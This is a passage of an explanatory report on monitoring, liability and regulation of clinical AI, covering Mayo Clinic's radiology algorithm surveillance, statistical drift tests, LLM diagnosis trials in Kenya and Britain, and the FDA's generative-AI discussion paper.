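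The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, wants to change this. In the autumn of 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports its argument that doctors should not have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the technology's development and deployment is outside their control. In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to put such a division into effect. As Bettelheim describes the policy:

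- **Doctors** would have legal protection when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended.
- **Developers** would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.
- **Hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors** would be responsible for harmful errors that result from a requirement to use a particular product.

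*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts. Such clauses can make a customer pay for claims against the vendor.

Other groups would place the burden elsewhere. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because many systems are too opaque for a hospital to find flaws easily. AdvaMed, the trade association for device makers, opposes monitoring rules that add work regardless of a product's risk. Medical Economics reported that even at a panel on the AMA's proposals, a speaker said doctors who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", though he also wanted developers to disclose what their tools can and cannot do.

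Legal protection could also weaken the fallback, because a doctor who cannot be sued for accepting a wrong output has one less reason to check it. Protecting only doctors who use a product "as intended" reduces this danger but also narrows the protection. The intended use of polyp software includes the doctor's own inspection of the bowel, so a doctor who missed a visible polyp because the software drew no box around it might not be protected.

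Doctors also take a legal risk when they override the software. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025) found that mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for missing an abnormality if AI had flagged it than if AI had missed it too. An endoscopist who fears the same reaction may remove every growth the software marks, including harmless ones. Removal carries a small risk of bleeding or a hole in the bowel wall.

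The law could even discourage clinics from letting doctors practice without the software. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care, the level of skill courts expect of a reasonable doctor, may come to include AI. If a clinic switched the software off to maintain its doctors' unaided skills and a doctor missed a cancer that day, the clinic might have to defend that decision. The AMA's rule for compulsory products would be hard to apply, even if months of required use had made the doctor less attentive, because no product was in use when the error occurred.

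## Mayo Clinic's radiology algorithms: detecting decline over months

An algorithm's performance can decline so gradually that a hospital may need months of results to notice. Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has published one of the few detailed accounts of how a hospital looks for such decline. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mayo monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it built in-house and has released since 2019. Most of them sharpen images or outline organs, and a person reviews the output of every one. The paper is therefore better evidence about how to monitor algorithms than about how often diagnostic networks decline.

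The 17 algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week in total. One that measures body composition on CT scans accounts for about 78% of the runs, while five others each run fewer than 20 times a week.

### What Mayo records

Mayo began systematic monitoring in the spring of 2024. It works on three timescales:

- **Daily.** Software emails IT staff when an algorithm crashes or uses too much memory. Anyone who sees a wrong output can file a ticket.
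- **Weekly.** The team checks how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed, and whether the scans and patients have changed. An alert goes out if a new scanner model appears or if a value such as slice thickness falls outside its previous range.
- **Yearly.** The team reviews each algorithm, asks its users for their opinions and looks for whatever the failed cases have in common.

None of this shows whether an output was correct. For three algorithms, specialists correct the outlines by hand and Mayo stores the corrected versions. The team can then compare the original and corrected outlines using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area they share divided by the sum of their areas (1 is a perfect match). For four others, radiologists can click to accept an output, send it for rework or reject it, but they can also use a result without clicking. For the rest, Mayo depends on tickets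 to learn of wrong outputs.

### What went wrong

Cook and colleagues describe four problems:

| What staff noticed | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of a program that maps nerve fibres on MRI fell to zero | A scan series had a new name, so the scans no longer reached the program | IT staff started it by hand, then changed the routing rules |
| Runs of a program that outlines the prostate fell to zero | Changes to the computer system had cut off its scans | Mayo retired it, because another model could do the job |
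| Clicks on the body composition results rose sharply | A new user was clicking on the wrong program's results | Mayo improved its training material |
| A program that outlines arteries in the head and neck often crashed | New CT scanners produced images that were too large for it | Mayo stopped sending it large images and developed a new model |

The crashes were the hardest failures to explain. Staff had reported many of them, but each case looked different until the yearly review compared all the failures. The program often ran for more than an hour on large images before failing. Specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries from scratch, compared with 19 when they started from the program's outline. Mayo now withholds images from the program if they are larger than 512 × 512 pixels or have slices thinner than 0.5 millimetres. In runtime assurance terms, this rule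 is an input monitor, and the specialists are the fallback.

None of the four problems was a measured fall in accuracy, but a patient can still come to harm if a scan never reaches the software. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026) gives an invented example in its guidance, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. A hospital uses software to move urgent head scans up the queue, but the software does not assess children. A radiographer notices a bleed on a child's scan and tells nobody, assuming that the software will flag it, and the child waits several hours for a report.

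### Changed inputs and worse performance

A hospital can test whether its patients and scans have changed, or whether the model has become less accurate. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue for keeping these tests separate. Each starts from an assumption that the data may contradict:

- Input test: *P*₀(*X*) = *P*₁(*X*)
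- Performance test: *M*₀ − *M*₁ ≤ τ

Here *P*₀(*X*) and *P*₁(*X*) are the input distributions in an earlier and a later period. *M*₀ and *M*₁ measure the model's performance, such as its sensitivity, in those periods, and τ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. A hospital can run the input test every week because that test needs no diagnoses, but it can run the performance test only after diagnoses are confirmed.

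One of Mayo's input tests is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value of a measurement, it compares the share of old scans at or below that value with the share of new scans, and takes the largest gap. If 30% of the old scans had slices 1 millimetre thick or less and 50% of the new ones do, the gap at 1 millimetre is 20 percentage points.

An input test can raise an alarm when the model is working well. Suppose patients' average age rises from 60 to 60.5, with a standard deviation of 15 years. With 20,000 patients in each period, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times, so the test would report a change even though half a year of age is unlikely to affect how well a network reads the patients' scans.

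Performance can also fall while the inputs stay the same, because of concept shift or a software update. The Royal College of Radiologists describes an audit that ran the old and new versions of a lung nodule measurement program on the same scans. The nodule counts differed in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change decisions about follow-up.

Dolin and colleagues propose testing first for a change in the data, and testing performance only if the data have changed. This requires fewer diagnoses, which are scarce, but it would miss a decline caused by an update to the model, since the patients and their diseases would be the same. A hospital should therefore also test performance after every software update. Dolin and colleagues add that an average can hide a decline in one group of patients.

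### Control charts

A control chart plots a number over time against an upper and a lower limit. Staff investigate any point outside the limits and treat variation inside them as ordinary. The limits are often three standard deviations above and below the usual average.

Mayo's nerve-fibre program runs about 29 times a week. If the count varies only by chance, its standard deviation is about √29, or 5.4, so limits set three standard deviations from the mean are about 13 and 45. A week with no runs falls well below the lower limit. But a program that runs four times a week has a standard deviation of 2 and a lower limit of −2, so the chart would not detect it stopping. Counting over four weeks solves this, because the expected count is then 16 and the lower limit is 4.

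Limits of this width produce a false alarm about once in 370 points, so seventeen weekly charts would give two or three a year, which a small team can handle.

Such charts are slow to detect a small but lasting change, because each point may stay inside the limits. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up the small deviations instead. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used one to check whether chest X-ray software had begun to report a finding more often. They first estimated the probability *p* that the software would report the finding in a patient of that age and sex. To test whether the odds have doubled, the chart changes its running total after each film by

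- ln(2 / (1 + *p*)) if the software reports the finding
- −ln(1 + *p*) if it does not

In the usual version of the chart, the total never goes below zero. If *p* is 10%, each positive film adds about 0.60 and each negative film subtracts about 0.095. While the software reports the finding in 10% of films, the total tends to fall back to zero. If the odds double, the software reports it in about 18% of films, and the total rises by an average of 0.03 per film. It would reach a limit of 4 after roughly 130 films.

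A hospital that takes 50 films a week would reach that point in less than three weeks. A chart of weekly counts would have an upper limit of about 11 positive films, and counts averaging nine would usually stay below it. Neither chart can distinguish a decline in the software from an outbreak of pneumonia, because both track the number of positive results and not their accuracy.

### How many patients a test of sensitivity needs

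To test accuracy itself, a hospital needs patients who have the disease. Suppose it wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from *s*₀ to *s*₁, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of confirmed positives it needs is

*n* = [(1.645 √(*s*₀(1 − *s*₀)) + 0.842 √(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁))) / (*s*₀ − *s*₁)]²

For a one-sided test, 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.842 to the 80% chance. For a fall from 90% to 80%, *n* is about 69. If 2% of patients have the disease, the hospital has to test about 3,450 people to find 69 who have it. The table compares falls of different sizes.

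| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed positives | Patients at 2% prevalence | Time at 100 patients a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 1,000 | 10 weeks |
| 80% | 69 | 3,450 | 8 months |
| 85% | 253 | 12,650 | almost 2½ years |

Over those eight months, the model would miss about 14 patients instead of seven. The calculation also assumes that the hospital knows the original sensitivity exactly. If the hospital has to estimate the 90% from an earlier period of the same length, it needs about 157 confirmed positives, and therefore about 7,850 patients, in each period.

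Confirmed positives must include patients whom the model missed. The Royal College of Radiologists outlines a simple audit for software that detects collapsed lungs, in which staff review every film the software flagged. This gives the positive predictive value but cannot reveal a fall in sensitivity, because the audit skips the films the software cleared. A more thorough version searches all the radiologists' reports for collapsed lungs and has an expert settle each disagreement between the reports and the software. It still leaves out any collapse that both the software and the radiologist missed.

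Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. A hospital that runs a separate test every month, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The hospital needs stricter limits for each test, or a control chart whose limits already allow for repeated checks.

### When treatment makes a correct prediction look wrong

A model that predicts future illness has a further difficulty, because staff act on its predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. Staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent 20 of those 40 cases.

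| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 40 | 20 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 10 | 10 |
| Apparent PPV | 40% | 20% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% |

The model is equally good in both columns. But a hospital that measured its accuracy before launch, while staff could not see the scores, would measure a much lower accuracy as soon as staff could see them. More effective treatment makes the model look less accurate, so the hospital might switch off a model that was saving lives.

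Checking for the disease instead of the outcome avoids some of this problem. A sepsis alert could count as correct if tests confirm a serious infection, even if antibiotics prevent organ failure. Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would give a cleaner measurement, but those patients might go without treatment they need. The problem is smaller for diseases that are already present, because a biopsy can confirm a cancer whatever the doctors do next.

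### Monitoring without diagnoses at two NHS trusts

Luis and colleagues studied whether hospitals could monitor commercial software without confirmed diagnoses. In their federated system, each hospital analyses its own images and shares only summary results. They simulated its use at two NHS trusts by running two chest X-ray products on 1,462 old films. The lead researcher works for Newton's Tree, which makes the system.

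The system first looked for unusual films by measuring how far each film's features were from the average. At the first trust, it flagged 78 of 898 films. The researchers had set the cut-off to flag close to a tenth of the films whatever their quality, so this number is not evidence of a problem. They say 90% of the flagged films had true quality faults, but their counts cover only 66 of the 78 (85%). Sixteen of those 66 showed implants or other medical devices, which retaking the film would not remove.

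The CUSUM charts signalled a change for four findings, three with one product and one with the other. Neither manufacturer had updated its software. Each chart had a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the researchers did not correct for the number of charts. With 20 findings and a chart for each direction of change, they would expect two false alarms among the 40 charts.

The third check was how often human readers accepted the software's output. At the first trust, agreement stayed at about 70% over ten sessions. At the second, it rose from about 71% to 83%, according to the researchers' statistical model. The readers there may have learned when to rely on the software, or they may have stopped checking it carefully, and nobody can tell which without diagnoses. If a hospital treats the radiologist's report as the truth, automation bias would make the software look more accurate over time.

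In the simulation, the system deleted its raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had collected the second trust's records, so the first two checks have results from only one trust. A hospital investigating a missed diagnosis six months later would also find the raw data deleted.

### What hospitals do in practice

Few hospitals seem to do anything this elaborate. Dolin and colleagues cite a review in which only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Some manufacturers may have unpublished plans.

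Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed six American and ten European radiologists in spring 2024 for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI, in many cases because their projects were still at an early stage. The most common method was to compare old AI results with radiologists' reports by hand. Only one radiologist described automating this with a language program. The researchers sought out people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so monitoring was probably even rarer elsewhere.

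The radiologists complained most often about lack of time, and some did this work unpaid. Several said colleagues do not record errors consistently, even when the screen has a button for it. One pointed out that "you often click the errors rather than the normals", which makes the software look worse than it is. Another had received no monitoring advice from the manufacturer. Most thought hospitals and manufacturers should share the responsibility.

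### Updating a model after approval

When surveillance finds a decline, the manufacturer may have to change the model. American rules let it plan for this by submitting a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they may have (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, *AEGIS*, 2026). Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans in August 2025.

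The rules do not specify which measurements to track or how much decline should trigger an update. Afdideh and colleagues propose testing every new version on the same set of cases and comparing it with a fixed standard. Comparing each version only with the previous one would let small losses accumulate. If the manufacturer tolerates a loss of up to two percentage points per update, five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass, and the model would end up 7.5 points worse.

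They also ask separately whether the new version is good enough to release and whether the version in use is still safe. They simulated this with a sepsis model over 11 rounds of retraining. In the last round, the new version had a sensitivity of 42.8%, below the 65% minimum, and the version in use was failing as well. A hospital in that position can only fall back on care without the model.

### Duties in the United States, the European Union and Britain

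American manufacturers do not have to report a gradual loss of accuracy, according to Afdideh and colleagues. The FDA has been considering how to monitor for it and asked for suggestions on 30 September 2025, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input On Real-World Performance Of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency asked what methods people already use at scale, what triggers a closer assessment and how they define a decline in performance. It stated that the request was not guidance and proposed no change in policy.

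The FDA issued draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life in January 2025. Finalising it is a priority for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026). The FDA (2026) has also asked for views on monitoring generative models. On 3 December, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that it was looking for hospitals to help develop a method, but gave no timetable.

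European device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products continuously and follow up clinical results. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including quality management, control of training data, continuous monitoring and records of changes. Under Article 43(4), changes that the manufacturer described in advance do not require a new assessment, much as under the American plans. It is still unclear which other changes are large enough to need one.

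These AI Act duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date is for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, which should include medical devices.

British manufacturers are also legally responsible for monitoring their products. Since October 2024, hospitals have had to keep a list of the software, and the version, they use to help interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. The Royal College of Radiologists also advises each department to name a person responsible for monitoring. It recommends checking whether staff use the software as intended, whether the software receives all the right images and returns results promptly, and whether those results are accurate.

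The guidance lets each hospital set its own thresholds for action. In its example, the software and radiologists disagree on 3% of collapsed-lung cases in one audit and 8% in a later one, which prompts a review and closer monitoring. By the sample-size formula, each audit would need roughly 100 such cases to detect that change reliably.

### Who has to act

Mayo could act quickly because it had built the algorithms and controlled which scans they received. A hospital that buys its software can stop using it or change which scans it receives, but usually only the manufacturer can repair the model. The Royal College of Radiologists therefore makes the hospital responsible for looking for the decline, suspending the software if necessary and reporting any incident to the British regulator, whether or not the manufacturer is involved. The manufacturer is responsible for investigating, then recalibrating,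 retraining or upgrading the model.

Someone in the hospital also needs the authority to suspend the software. At the University of Michigan, a committee with that power switched off the sepsis alerts in April 2020. According to Health Data Management, Schabacker advises hospitals to decide before they introduce a tool who can override a single output, who can suspend the tool across a unit and who can declare it safe to use again.

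The last of these decisions may need the most evidence. To show that a repaired model's sensitivity is back at 90% rather than 80%, a hospital needs about 83 confirmed positives, which takes about 4,150 patients at 2% prevalence. The hospital can avoid most of the wait for new cases by running the repaired model on stored scans from the months of the decline, because it already knows many of those patients' diagnoses.

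## Language models that diagnose: unrestricted questions and answers

Mayo Clinic could protect its artery program by withholding images above a certain size, but a large language model accepts anything a person can type, so nobody can list in advance the inputs it should reject. To write an answer, the model gives every possible next word (or part of a word) a probability, the software picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

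A language model answers in free text instead of giving a score, so a hospital has no threshold to adjust, and someone has to judge what each answer means before anyone can count errors. An answer can name the right disease and still give dangerous advice about how soon to see a doctor. The model picks words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different days. A setting called temperature controls how much the choice of words varies.

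Many products send their questions to another company's model, which that company may update while the product keeps its name. A trial's results therefore apply only to the model it tested. The largest trials used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was released in 2024 and has had several successors.

### A model that checks the clinician's notes

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Whenever an officer finishes an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, along with local guidelines and examples. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, and the officer can open the feedback or ignore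 it. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but the officer can leave the decision unchanged.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* how much the timing of the checks mattered. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

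Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Physicians who did not know which officers had it then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. From March on, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

These figures are based on written notes, so a tool that prompts officers to write more can seem to improve care more than it does. Pairs of physicians also agreed only weakly on whether a visit contained an error, scoring between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared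 with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

A later trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed patients' health more closely. It randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without a tool that again used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers calculate that this range amounts to between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

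The notes did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. But the trial found no difference in antibiotic use for fever, unnecessary malaria treatment, or the diagnosis of high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost four cents.

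The health benefit may be real but small, because most patients in primary care get better anyway. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. The average can hide benefits to individual patients. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credits AI Consult and says she would have missed it on any other day.

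### Patients asking a chatbot

Patients who ask a chatbot have no clinician to examine them or decide which facts matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios and asked them to imagine being the patient. Participants had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use.

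| | Relevant condition named | Right action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than people who used their own sources. In their public summary, Bean and colleagues make the stronger claim that people are better off with an online search or their own judgement.

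A written scenario helps the model a great deal because somebody with medical knowledge has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order. A patient with bleeding around the brain might mention only a bad headache and leave out that it began within seconds. According to the University of Oxford, the researchers found that users often did not know what to tell the model, that small changes in wording led to very different answers, and that users struggled to separate good advice from bad when an answer contained both. The researchers also read 30 of the conversations. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, participants often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers.

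Errors at each step compound. Suppose 60% of users supply the decisive facts, the model then names the right condition 95% of the time, and 60% of those users pick it out from the several conditions in the answer. Only 34% end up with the right condition (0.60 × 0.95 × 0.60), although the model would score 95% in an exam. Giving the model more medical knowledge would barely raise that 34%, but having it ask better questions and answer more clearly could.

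The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might answer questions more carefully or be too frightened to do so. StatsChat's *Medical chatbots* (2026) also points out that the researchers chose these three models because they did well when given the information directly. The gap between the two rows is therefore a fair measure of what happened in this study's conversations, but newer models may handle conversations differently.

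Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on complete written cases, so missing facts cannot explain its failures. They wrote 60 cases and presented each in 16 versions, producing 960 responses, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Three physicians had independently decided how urgent each case was.

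ChatGPT Health did well on moderately urgent cases but badly on the most and least urgent ones. It recommended care that was not urgent enough for 52% of emergencies and too urgent for 65% of non-urgent cases. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* reports that it recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, and for impending respiratory failure, it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

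The 960 responses come from only 60 cases, and few of those can have been emergencies, so the 52% could change a lot with different cases. The result fits the Oxford data, where models given the full scenario named a relevant condition far more often than they chose the right action. A model can name a disease correctly and still be wrong about how long the patient can wait. The test covered ChatGPT Health as it was in early 2026, and OpenAI can change the underlying model at any time.

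### Doctors consulting a chatbot

Access to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, did not clearly improve doctors' diagnoses in a 2024 trial, although doctors should get more out of a chatbot than patients do because they know which facts matter. Agweyu and colleagues cite this trial as one of two randomised trials by Goh and colleagues that tested whether GPT-4 helps doctors. The 50 American physicians in the 2024 trial diagnosed written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only their usual references, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

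The physicians with GPT-4 therefore had access to better answers than they gave. Some may have asked it narrow questions, as they would a search engine, or dismissed suggestions that did not fit their own diagnosis. GPT-4 helped more in the 2025 trial on treatment decisions, where the 92 physicians scored 6.5 points higher with it but took about two minutes longer per case.

Both trials supplied the facts in writing. In a clinic, the doctor decides what to type, and a doctor who has settled on the wrong diagnosis may leave out the finding that contradicts it. Penda's tool has the same limit because GPT-4o receives only what the officer has recorded.

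### What a second model catches

A runtime monitor for free text has to judge meaning, so another language model is the obvious candidate. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Penda, although the model there reviews a human's work. Korom and colleagues compared the last colour that AI Consult gave in each category with the physicians' ratings. The table shows the share of visits with an error in that category. It includes officers without the tool, for whom the software recorded its colours but did not display them.

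| Last colour | History-taking | Choice of tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

A red result for diagnosis or treatment was a useful warning, but the physicians still found a wrong diagnosis in a fifth of green visits and a treatment error in a third. For the choice of tests, the colour made no difference. Since the physicians often disagreed with one another, some of these "errors" may be matters of opinion.

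In the later trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the accompanying advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4.2%. Clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and rejected it in 23.2%. The experts thought the officer's response was justified in only 28.4%. Most of the lost benefit therefore seems to come from how officers responded to the advice.

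Coaching can narrow that gap. In the first month of Penda's earlier rollout, officers with the tool ended almost as many visits on a red alert as officers who could not see the alerts. Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote it, and told officers how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending on red fell to 20% among officers with the tool, compared with 40% among those without it. Treatment errors were 4.3% lower with the tool before this campaign, a difference that could have been chance, and 12.7% lower after it began. The randomised trial added no such incentives, which may be one reason it found so little effect on health.

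Officers with the tool also came to trigger fewer alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check of any category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% for officers without the tool. The first group seem to have learned from the alerts while the tool was on, but nobody tested what happened after Penda switched it off.

A chatbot for patients would need a second model to review the first one's answers, which Penda's studies did not test. The two models could share blind spots, as the haemorrhage networks at Stanford did. Korom and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate the same kind of notes that physicians rated. By GPT-4.1's ratings, treatment errors fell by 21.5%, compared with 12.7% by the physicians' ratings. GPT-4.1 may simply give higher marks to the kind of notes that GPT-4o's advice produces.

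### Repeated answers, fixed rules and handover

Another check is to ask the model the same question several times and withhold the answer if the replies conflict, but this misses errors that the model makes consistently. Suppose a patient describes an emergency, and the model wrongly advises waiting in 30% of runs. Five runs will conflict 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵ − 0.3⁵), so the software will usually withhold the answer. If the model advises waiting in 95% of runs, all five will agree on the wrong advice 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

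This check also depends on the temperature setting. Penda ran GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.1, which makes replies vary little, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that they are correct. Rewording the question each time would be a harder test, because wording mattered so much in the Oxford study. Neither that study nor the trials in Kenya used such a check, so they do not show how many harmful answers it would stop.

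Fixed rules are easier to verify. Before it used language models, Penda built decision trees for some common conditions into its records system. Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, though Penda was also running other improvement projects. But the rules covered too few conditions to help much with the variety of patients that officers see in a day.

A developer could write a rule that sends anyone who mentions crushing chest pain to hospital, regardless of the model's answer. This would protect patients who use the expected words, but a list of alarming phrases would probably miss many of the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, because the danger in most of them was not obvious. Even a safeguard for a known danger can fail. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health's suicide-crisis messages appeared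 more reliably in lower-risk cases than when a user described how they intended to harm themselves.

Rules can instead make the decision while the model handles the conversation. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says that UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, works this way. (Mesko, who found that no authorised device is built on a language model, apparently did not count UpDoc.) This design is close to the Simplex architecture, because the part that nobody can verify does not choose the action. However, the rules give the wrong result if the model has misunderstood what the patient wrote.

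Handing a case over to a clinician takes seconds at Penda, where the clinician is already in the room. A consumer chatbot can only advise the user to seek care, and the user then has to believe the advice, travel and perhaps pay. If 1,000 people used a chatbot with ChatGPT Health's error rates, including 20 with an emergency and 600 with nothing urgent, it would tell about 10 of the 20 to wait too long. It would also tell about 390 of the 600 to seek care sooner than they needed to, and clinics would have to absorb the extra visits.

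### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, covers risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The agency presents it as a basis for comments, not as guidance or a change of policy. The paper leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to take the steps discussed.

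The paper sorts each function of a product by how independently it acts and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Independence has four levels: information that does not direct the user, information that directs the user to act, action under a clinician's supervision, and fully autonomous action. Innolitics reports these examples for two of the levels:

| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
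|---|---|---|
| Directs the user to act | Suggesting hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain, or how to change an insulin dose |
| Acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection | Ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive a product is by the substance of its answers, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the product's risk level. It would also assess whole conversations, because a chat that begins with general information can end in an instruction. Sending everyone to hospital would count as a failure, as would missing emergencies.

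The FDA borrows from medical education in its approach to testing. It argues that "it may be unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input" (quoted by Digital Health Insights), just as no exam covers every patient a student will meet. A product would first undergo standard tests of its safety, clinical skill and reliability. These would check, for instance, whether it recognises an emergency as a conversation develops, asks the necessary follow-up questions, calculates doses correctly and gives consistent answers to reworded questions.

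The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists the options as past patient data, silent operation in a clinic, conversations with actors who play patients, clinicians' review of real cases, and prospective studies. Not every product would need a prospective study. The Oxford study is a good reason to be strict about this step, because in it neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predicted how badly real users would do.

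The paper's most consequential idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitors the product closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the standard tests, having clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking for drift. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies prepare such products for the FDA, strongly favours this trade-off. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of a model for one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trade-offs before but has been reluctant to make them.

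A widely used chatbot could give many patients wrong answers before monitoring reveals a problem. Digital Health, citing OpenAI, reports that about 40 million American adults use ChatGPT for health advice each day. If an audit like the one for chest X-rays found no serious errors in 3,000 conversations, it would show a rate below 1 in 1,000. But a rate just below that limit could still mean nearly 40,000 serious errors a day.

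Manufacturers also have to monitor for changes they did not make, such as updates by the company that supplies the underlying model. The FDA asks how manufacturers can detect and respond to these updates. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) mentions contracts and technical controls as possibilities. The FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to cite in their applications. The finished product would still need its own evaluation.

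Agents can do more harm because they plan and carry out several steps and can use other software, for example to order a test. The FDA proposes no separate rules for them but asks whether they need extra oversight. It suggests testing whether an agent detects when a tool has failed and whether it stops for human approval before an irreversible action. Like the monitor in an aircraft, this stop comes before the command takes effect. It protects patients only if the person approving the action has the time and information to refuse.

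### Competing comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, healthcare providers and device companies.

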